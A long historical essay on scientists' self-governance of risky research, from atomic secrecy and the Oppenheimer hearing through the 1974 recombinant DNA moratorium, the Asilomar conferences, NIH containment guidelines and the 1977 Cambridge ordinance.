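The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, helped by wartime spying that predated the 1946 Act. Aidinoff and Kaiser still judge the secrecy system relatively ineffective against proliferation, and so complex that it cut off legitimate research and responsible private investment. Congress evidently agreed in part. The 1946 Act had allowed declassification only where publication would not harm national security. A new Act in 1954 changed the test to "undue risk" and gave companies access to reactor data.

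### The quarrel with Britain and Canada

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders promised one another "full and effective co-operation" on atomic energy. Britain had given up its work at home during the war and now wanted the data to build plants. By President Truman's account in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, the committee handling such questions reached a complete deadlock on 15 April 1946, and Prime Minister Attlee protested. In a letter the State Department later published, Canada pointed out that it had given the Americans full information on all its activities. The Americans replied that they did not want anything to compromise the United Nations talks on atomic energy.

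That August, the Act settled the argument by forbidding any exchange on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that McMahon's original bill had offered some prospect of exchange. Co-operation was already failing four months before the Act, so the law was not the only cause of the breakdown, but it left the President without the freedom to repair it. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress did not restore close co-operation on weapons until 1958.

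### Oppenheimer's hearing

The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would see restricted data. Since nearly everything about nuclear weapons was restricted data, a scientist who lost clearance could no longer give informed advice about them, which left critics of policy vulnerable. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities used leaks and hearings against the scientists' Federation. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that anti-communism hit young nuclear physicists harder than any other academic group.

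J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos and then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, which in October 1949 recommended against taking the lead in developing a hydrogen bomb. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-member board heard the case the following spring and decided against him two to one. Time's *The Atom* reported the majority's view that "any doubts whatsoever" must be resolved in favour of security. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June 1954.

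The case against Oppenheimer had substance. He waited eight months to report that an intermediary had sought atomic information for the Soviet Union, and when he did report it, in 1943, he told an army security officer a story that he later called a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". He then refused for months to name the intermediary, Haakon Chevalier, a friend he was still visiting in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) majority found "fundamental defects" in his character and said it had attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb.

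That last claim is hard to accept in full. One of the majority's six examples of dishonesty was Oppenheimer's description of the 1949 advice as "surprisingly unanimous", although he had a letter from an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, that leaned against that advice. Much of the rest had been in government files for a decade while he went on advising. His contract was due to expire on 30 June, one day after the decision, so the Commission could have let it lapse. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert considered this in a separate Atomic Energy Commission opinion but still voted to declare him a risk. Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth*, found him completely loyal and not a security risk. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

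### Physicists in public

While some physicists advised the government, others tried to influence it from outside. Young scientists from the wartime laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in late 1945 to fight a War Department bill that would have given officers a large part in running atomic energy. They lobbied for McMahon's bill and won a civilian Commission. Opponents in the House tried to return the project to the army for five years, and a motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes, so the lobbying probably mattered. But the law that established civilian control also contained the restricted-data rule, which was far from what the scientists had asked for.

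Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the same months, with Eugene Rabinowitch, a signatory of the Franck Report, as a founding editor. From 1947 its cover carried the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin* gave physicists a regular place to argue about policy in public, though it is hard to identify a government decision that it changed.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 had a more traceable result. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote it, and Einstein signed it days before his death. The other nine signatories included Joseph Rotblat and Frédéric Joliot, who had turned down Szilard sixteen years earlier. The manifesto warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia.

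The Pugwash meetings continued in private, with scientists attending as individuals, though many had influence with their governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants worked on the idea of sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and within months Khrushchev had proposed a version of it to Kennedy. This is good evidence that ideas travelled from the meetings to the negotiators, but weaker evidence that the meetings affected the 1963 test-ban treaty, which did not cover underground tests and so needed no stations.

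On 4 March 1969 students and faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped research for a day to protest against the military use of science. It was more a strike than a moratorium, since nobody considered that day's experiments dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of the protest. After further protests MIT gave up its missile-guidance laboratory, which continued the same work as an independent company.

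### From physics into biology

Some physicists left the field for biology. Szilard had planned to do so before he thought of the chain reaction. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), his biographer says that Szilard had met Max Delbrück, a Berlin physicist who was turning to biology, and had come to think that biology might be the next great theoretical field. In September 1933 he was about to start as a demonstrator in physiology in London when the chain reaction distracted him for over a decade, and he made the change after the war. Maurice Wilkins, who had worked on uranium separation at Berkeley, also moved to biology and shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA.

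The careers of Delbrück, Szilard and Wilkins do not show that physicists brought secrecy or prepublication review into molecular biology. Delbrück could not have brought the physicists' precautions with him, because he left physics before fission was discovered, and Szilard's original motive for the move was curiosity. Wilkins did take up the cause of responsibility and became president of a British society for it in 1969, but this is evidence of a shared concern, not of a transfer of practices.

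The campaign against biological weapons has a clearer link to the physicists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, took part in Pugwash's study group on the subject and helped organise a petition in which some 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson to review American policy. The campaigners met resistance within their own profession. In a University of Minnesota dissertation, Vogel describes how leading microbiologists organised the wartime weapons programme, went on advising the military and helped to discipline dissent among colleagues.

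Johnson made no changes, but in November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons after an official review to which Meselson had contributed papers. Officials also doubted the weapons' military value, so the scientists were probably urging a decision that the government was already inclined to make. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

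### Containment at Fort Detrick

Laboratory containment came out of the biological weapons programme. At Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick, the army grew dangerous germs in large quantities, and some of its staff caught them. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports that more than 145 workers had confirmed laboratory infections between 1943 and 1950. None of them died, though some never fully recovered. Three workers died of infections in later years.

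Arnold Wedum, a physician who ran the safety division, treated these infections as an engineering problem, whereas microbiologists had tended to see them as a sacrifice that went with the work. In November 1953, he acknowledged a "well justified pride in our martyrs" before arguing for change, as quoted in Invention & Technology's *Why There Hasn't Been An Anthrax Outbreak*. His staff investigated each infection, and his engineers put the riskiest steps inside safety cabinets, ventilated enclosures that keep workers from inhaling germs. Before an experiment with a dangerous organism, according to the American Biological Safety Association, staff reviewed the whole procedure, pressurised the equipment to find leaks, and rehearsed repeatedly with bacteria they considered harmless while samplers tested the air.

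Wedum later turned this experience into a way of estimating risk. He proposed four indicators, including how many laboratory infections an organism had already caused and how small a dose could infect a person. A laboratory could then match its equipment to the hazard, which is the reasoning behind the numbered biosafety levels that followed. The fine-particle filters in later cabinets go back to the Manhattan Project's efforts to trap radioactive dust, but the method of estimating risk came from Detrick's infection records. It had nothing to do with keeping knowledge from an enemy, although the army classified Wedum (1953), *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, as secret.

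The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) credits better facilities and practices with a significant fall in infections at Detrick's medical laboratories and elsewhere. The army also vaccinated its workers, so it is hard to say how much of the fall at Detrick was due to the cabinets. Other laboratories adopted the methods anyway. In 1955 Detrick's safety staff began holding conferences for the army's biological laboratories, and by the mid-1960s staff from universities, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health were attending them.

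## Biologists pause recombinant DNA research, 1971–1975

By 1970, the safety methods from Fort Detrick had reached few of the molecular biologists working with viruses and bacteria. Many came from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they handled viruses on open tables and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged glass tubes.

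Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, hoped to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned the reverse, putting SV40 genes into the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in people. He telephoned Berg on 28 June to object.

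According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger in the plan to put SV40 into bacteria. He asked other scientists, and some felt there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more. By the winter he had dropped the plan. Mertz had already given it up because she thought society should decide whether it wanted genetic engineering.

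The laboratory went on making recombinant DNA in test tubes. In October 1971 David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA, producing the first such molecule from two unrelated species, but nobody put it into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz found that when the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA, the ends can stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. She made SV40 hybrids this way and destroyed them in a steriliser, but that November she and a colleague published the method.

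By March 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had used it to join two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and had grown the result in *E. coli*. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, with help from John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who had not told Berg. Berg's group had been well placed to do this first but lost the credit by holding back. Szilard had tried to spare physicists the same loss in 1939.

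### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the safety of work on tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any virus they studied caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, apparently without any change in cancer rates. But when Berg tested his own laboratory staff, all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure.

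Cohen had wanted to keep the plasmid experiment quiet until it was published, but Boyer described it that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The participants discussed them for about half an hour on the last morning. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish their request, which *Science* printed in September.

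The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists were constantly phoning him for materials, and when he asked about the risks of their planned experiments, he found they had not considered them. Seven scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

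They did so in July, in a letter with eleven signatories that appeared in *Science* and *Nature*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 experiments would make plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
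- Type 2 experiments would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," a letter published in 1974, asked researchers to weigh other experiments with animal DNA carefully, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its signers acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with few data, and that their recommendations would mean postponing or possibly abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

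### What the biologists took from physics

Some of the biologists had the atomic bomb in mind. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause human cancer. After the 1974 letter, Berg looked for precedents. He read Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt and the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction in space, but Distillations reports that he found nothing to guide him.

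Szilard's attempt to stop publication was a closer precedent for the moratorium than Einstein's letter, which urged the government to take an interest in uranium. Time's *Doomsday*, an article about the DNA controversy, made the comparison with Szilard's attempt, saying that scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939. But there is no good evidence that Berg's committee copied Szilard's scheme. Breit's wartime committee, another Academy body that worked through the journals, is also only a parallel. The biologists took from physics a sense of what could happen if they spoke up too late, but they worked out the moratorium largely for themselves.

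Berg's committee also differed from Szilard in holding back experiments rather than results. It discussed the methods openly and began its letter by summarising recent successes. Secrecy suited the physicists' fear that a reader might build a weapon, but it would not have stopped an organism from escaping the laboratory, which was what the biologists feared.

A pause on experiments also withstands a violation better than a secret does. If one laboratory had ignored the biologists' moratorium, the other laboratories' restraint would still have reduced the total danger.

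### Why the pause held

Everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study that draws on interviews with Berg and another signatory, David Baltimore. Since nobody was inspecting laboratories, this can only mean that no breach became known. Some scientists did interrupt their work. Baltimore put aside polio studies that used the new technique, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments already under way and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

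The field was small, and the people best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and other researchers had to ask Berg or Cohen for materials. The signatories also had the Academy's endorsement, which Szilard had lacked.

Most of the researchers also shared a funder, the NIH. It paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its guidance. This control over funding mattered more for the later rules than for the pause, which the scientists had asked for without any threat to their grants. But it gave them good reason to expect that the NIH would eventually enforce whatever they agreed on.

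The letter also asked for a pause in only two types of experiment and promised a meeting within months to discuss next steps. Even so, it caused resentment abroad. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a Swiss-based biologist who had heard a colleague say that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", exploring their first results while a moratorium kept others out. Berg responded by adding Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, to the organising committee. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, paid for European scientists to attend.

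Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that self-governance efforts are more likely in small fields, with help from gatekeepers such as journals, and when governments look ready to step in. Szilard also had a small field and a cooperative editor, so those two conditions cannot have been enough. Unlike Szilard, who had no date for ending the silence as war approached, the biologists had an end date and no enemy who would gain if they waited seven months.

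Few companies were competing to use recombinant DNA yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, but the application did not break the moratorium. Later in the decade, several teams raced to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. With that kind of competition, the moratorium might have failed.

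### Who came to Asilomar and what they left out

The second Asilomar meeting opened on 24 February 1975 and lasted three and a half days. Berg chose the final list of roughly 150 participants. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Nearly all were molecular biologists or other laboratory scientists, with a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, and the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

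The organisers limited the agenda to accidents and deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, though one working group used its report to warn about military uses and recommend an international ban. On the third morning someone handed out an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists. The group wrote that biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

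Even this limited agenda was difficult. Three working groups presented proposals:

- The plasmid group proposed long and detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of its members had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.
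- All but one of the virus group thought that existing rules for tumour viruses, written by the National Cancer Institute, would do for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of the NIH, the lone dissenter, wanted to wait for safer carriers for the DNA.
- The third group, which dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put experiments on random fragments of that DNA in its highest class of hazard. This dismayed researchers, because few laboratories had the containment they would need.

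### The lawyers' evening

On the last evening Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, introduced a panel of lawyers. Alexander Capron told the scientists that their group was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a social decision. Roger Dworkin then explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. The lawyers said that a technician might sue the head of the laboratory if there were an accident.

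Berg later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". In Fredrickson's account, they made the scientists resolve to close ranks and show that they could finish what they had started. Both reactions probably help explain why people who had argued for three days accepted a compromise the next morning. The main ideas of the compromise were already under discussion when the lawyers spoke, and the organisers stayed up that night turning them into a draft.

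### Matching containment to risk

The scientists could not agree on how dangerous a given experiment was, and they had deferred many of the studies that might have told them. The organisers proposed a principle that did not depend on settling this first. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the final version of their draft, called for the strength of containment to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Precautions would start strict and change as researchers learned more.

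The organisers took many of their physical containment methods from laboratories that already handled germs. The lowest level followed ordinary practice in clinical laboratories, and the highest used buildings designed for very infectious organisms. This borrowing within biology is documented, and the reasoning resembles Wedum's at Detrick.

In biological containment, a newer idea, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, along with vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell) that could grow only in those bacteria. Brenner led a session on it on the second afternoon that aroused great interest, though he had not invented the idea. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector by morning.

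The statement combined the two kinds of containment in four levels:

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for steps that create a spray | The safest strains and vectors available |
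| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, cabinets for transfers, lower air pressure inside than outside | Strains and vectors with a much reduced ability to multiply outside |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Strains and vectors rigorously tested to stay confined |

A few experiments stayed off limits. Researchers were not to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, or to grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

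Biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, let researchers proceed without the most secure laboratories, which were scarce. For example, someone working with a purified and harmless piece of a virus could begin in a moderate-risk laboratory and move to a low-risk one when safer bacteria became available. The NIH later set a standard that, on average, no more than one in 100 million of these bacteria should survive outside. Grace notes that the bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed, so they offered less protection than expected.

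On the final morning, Brenner asked for a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. Participants then argued over details until lunch, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The next day, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

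### Whether Asilomar succeeded

The organisers came to consider Asilomar a success, despite the angry public debate that followed. Berg told Grace that scientists had earned trust by raising the dangers themselves, and Baltimore has said that without Asilomar "things would have been a lot worse". *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls it a "remarkable success story" and points to the insulin, vaccines and crops that recombinant DNA later made possible. The paper adds that private companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

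The research went ahead and led to these products, but that is not evidence that Asilomar made it safe. Grace concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent". In 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment, and the NIH began to relax its rules that year. The caution may nonetheless have been reasonable, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a short delay. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known at the time that the danger was small. Grace also credits the conference with improving laboratory safety generally, which many newcomers to microbiology badly needed.

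It is harder to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the harm. If it could destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped much of the field if they had sensed only moderate danger, because they wanted to get back to work and avoid regulation. Grace wrote the case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. When MIRI released it, the institute noted that Asilomar had plausibly averted regulation, and that whether this was good depends on whether such research is better left unregulated.

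Critics of the conference object mainly to who decided and what they considered. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader ethical and social consequences (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Yi counts Weiner, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut among those who find Asilomar too technocratic. Krimsky argued that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. Berg already knew about the Stanford patent, which supports Krimsky's point about commercial uses.

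The critics have good evidence that the scientists wanted to keep control. Fredrickson, who is sympathetic to the scientists, says they wanted this on their last evening. More evidence comes from January 1978, when American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and recommended much looser containment for work with viruses. The NIH adopted most of their advice. Cassata and de Chadarevian, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, note that Britain's advisory group on genetic manipulation, which included representatives of the public, was not officially invited to the meeting.

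A broader agenda may not have produced better safety rules. The participants barely reached agreement on laboratory accidents in three and a half days, and would probably have failed if they had also tried to settle questions about weapons and altering human beings. That is a fair defence of a narrow first meeting, but the organisers did not arrange a second one on the wider questions. In 1976 the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up some of those questions at its own hearings.

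### Back to Asilomar, 2025

By its fiftieth anniversary, Asilomar had become a common model for scientists facing a new technology, and AI researchers had held their own meeting there in 2017. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered 300 people from six continents at the same conference centre, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Their programme included artificial cells, AI in biotechnology and organisms designed for release.

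Participants in the 2025 meeting drafted and endorsed 27 separate statements, called "entreaties", rather than one joint agreement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each needed support from only about a tenth of those attending, so none necessarily represents the view of the whole meeting. The subjects included mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The entreaty in Lee, Chen and Kong (2025), *A Statement of Shared Stewardship*, came from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnologies, a subject absent from the 1975 programme.

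Some participants also questioned the principle behind the 1975 agreement. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by a session organiser, points out that the first conference largely equated safety with containment. That approach does not work for crops or for microbes meant to clean up pollution, because they are intended for use outside the laboratory.

The wider range of people and subjects did not satisfy everyone. On the second day, GMWatch published an open statement in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), in which campaigners, scientists and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals from the meeting. Like Science for the People in 1975, they objected to scientists regulating themselves.

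## Review boards for genetic engineering and human subjects, 1974–1983

The Asilomar statement carried no penalties, and NIH officials expected voluntary compliance to weaken with time. Over the next sixteen months, the agency turned the statement into detailed rules, set up committees to apply them, and made compliance a condition of its grants.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had created in October 1974 at the request of Berg's group, drafted the guidelines. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), many letters criticized the committee's first full draft, most of them for being too lax. A new subcommittee revised it. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Its members had little evidence, and admitted that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about,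 or voted upon" but not known.

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, put the draft guidelines before a public meeting that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He issued the final version on 23 June 1976. It was considerably stricter than the Asilomar statement. For example, it required one of the two most secure kinds of laboratory for putting the part of the monkey virus SV40 that does not cause cancer into a bacterial plasmid, which the Asilomar statement would have allowed with minimal containment.

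### The committees and the money behind them

Under the guidelines, the scientist in charge of a project assessed its hazards and chose the precautions. A biohazards committee at the scientist's institution, later called an institutional biosafety committee, had to certify to NIH that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The scientists who judged the grant application on its merits also checked the precautions independently. The national committee settled disputed cases, approved large cultures of anything harmful, and certified weakened bacteria as safe enough to use.

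The guidelines required the local committees to keep minutes that the public could inspect and to have access to someone who could judge "community attitudes", but did not reserve a seat for anyone from the community.

NIH could end the funding of a project that broke the rules. It made nearly all its grants to institutions, so a university had its own reason to make its biologists comply. This sanction was much stronger than any available to Szilard or the organisers of Asilomar, but it applied only to people who took NIH money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies adopted the rules for the research they funded, and that most companies followed them although no federal rule required it.

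Congress considered closing this gap. Bills introduced in 1977 and 1978 ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two of them passed committee, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

### How an experiment got its levels

As at Asilomar, the guidelines matched containment to estimated risk. They graded laboratories from P1 (open benches) to P4 (a sealed area or separate building). A second scale graded the bacteria, which were forms of K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was the ordinary strain with suitable vectors, EK2 was a version weakened so that it would rarely survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened version that had passed further tests. Some of these bacteria did not yet exist in 1976.

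Suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to find a particular mouse gene. The usual method was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the mouse's DNA and putting the random pieces into bacteria. The biologist would have worked through the guidelines roughly as follows:

1. Check the list of forbidden experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs. Mouse DNA was not on it.
2. Look up the source of the DNA. Random pieces from a mammal other than a primate required P3 and EK2.
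3. See whether purification would help. If the biologist could first purify the wanted DNA to at least 99 per cent and show that it was free of harmful genes, the requirement dropped one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
4. After cloning the gene, study it thoroughly. With good evidence that it was harmless, the biologist could ask NIH for permission to continue at P2 and EK1.

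The same shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. Frog DNA needed only P2 and EK2. The committee thought primate DNA more dangerous because it is closer to human DNA and could carry viruses. Letting biologists trade a step of physical containment for a step of biological containment was a practical convention, but nobody had measured whether the two steps gave equal protection.

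NIH also argued on theoretical grounds that an escaped organism would probably die out, because foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. In its example, a new organism starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitor. After 207 generations, or about eight days for bacteria that divide hourly, it has fallen to one in a million. NIH acknowledged that the argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance might.

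### Loosening the rules

The guidelines provided for a review at least once a year, and in December 1978 NIH issued a revised version with a regular procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposal had to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the national committee discussed it in public. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

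After that, the rules loosened quickly. About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used *E. coli* K-12, and in January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many of them. Many scientists now had to notify only their local committee. In July 1981 NIH exempted most K-12 work from the guidelines. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, from a later version of the guidelines, merely recommends the lowest level of physical containment for exempt laboratory work, so the mouse experiment that had needed a P3 laboratory in 1976 could move to an ordinary bench.

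The main evidence for these changes was that nobody had been harmed and that scientists increasingly believed they had overestimated the danger. NIH published its proposed risk-assessment plan in April 1979, four months after the first relaxed version took effect, so the early loosening probably relied more on experience and expert judgement than on experiments designed to find harm. That judgement has held up well. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists most K-12 cloning as exempt.

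In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the NIH guidelines voluntary and abolishing the penalties. A working group disagreed. In February 1982 the national committee voted 17 to 3 for a version by the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH could therefore tighten the rules again without rebuilding the system.

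### From P1–P4 to biosafety levels 1–4

NIH took its four physical containment levels from laboratories that handled known germs. Its impact statement says that the levels approximate the precautions the CDC recommended for agents of minimal, ordinary, special and extreme hazard. This borrowing is documented, but it took place within biology. In a later version of the guidelines, NIH's *Appendix G. Physical Containment* defines the levels as Biosafety Levels 1 to 4. The CDC manual uses the same names, and Anthropic adapted them for its AI safety levels.

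Biosafety levels cover only the physical half of the 1976 system. The other half, biological containment, never became part of the familiar scale.

### Cambridge holds a hearing

The day NIH issued its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing that evening on recombinant DNA. Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in the city. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Harvard had announced a meeting about the building in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and Vellucci learned of the dispute from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*.

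At the opening of the hearing, Vellucci said that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake" (quoted in Aidinoff and Kaiser). He enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem, but he also asked reasonable questions. He wanted to know why such a laboratory belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what would go into the sewers. When he asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if it were happening in nearby Brookline, where the dean lived, the dean said he would sympathise with Vellucci's position.

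At a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without a view. He instead appointed Cambridge residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a nun who worked for a hospital, and a former mayor,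 Daniel Hayes. The board also included Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People, so it was not quite as neutral as Sullivan intended.

The board met twice a week that autumn, questioned Harvard and MIT researchers, and held public debates. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. They wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their task. The organisers of Asilomar had also left aside some of the same questions.

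On 7 February Vellucci proposed a complete ban. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that after it failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines law within the city and added several requirements:

- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least grade EK2.
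- Nobody could do an experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's biohazards committee needed a member from the technical staff and a community representative approved by the city.
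- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.

The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Under these rules, a biologist could still do the shotgun experiment with mouse DNA, but not with monkey DNA. The ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, whoever paid for them, so it covered private companies, which Congress had been unable to bring under the rules.

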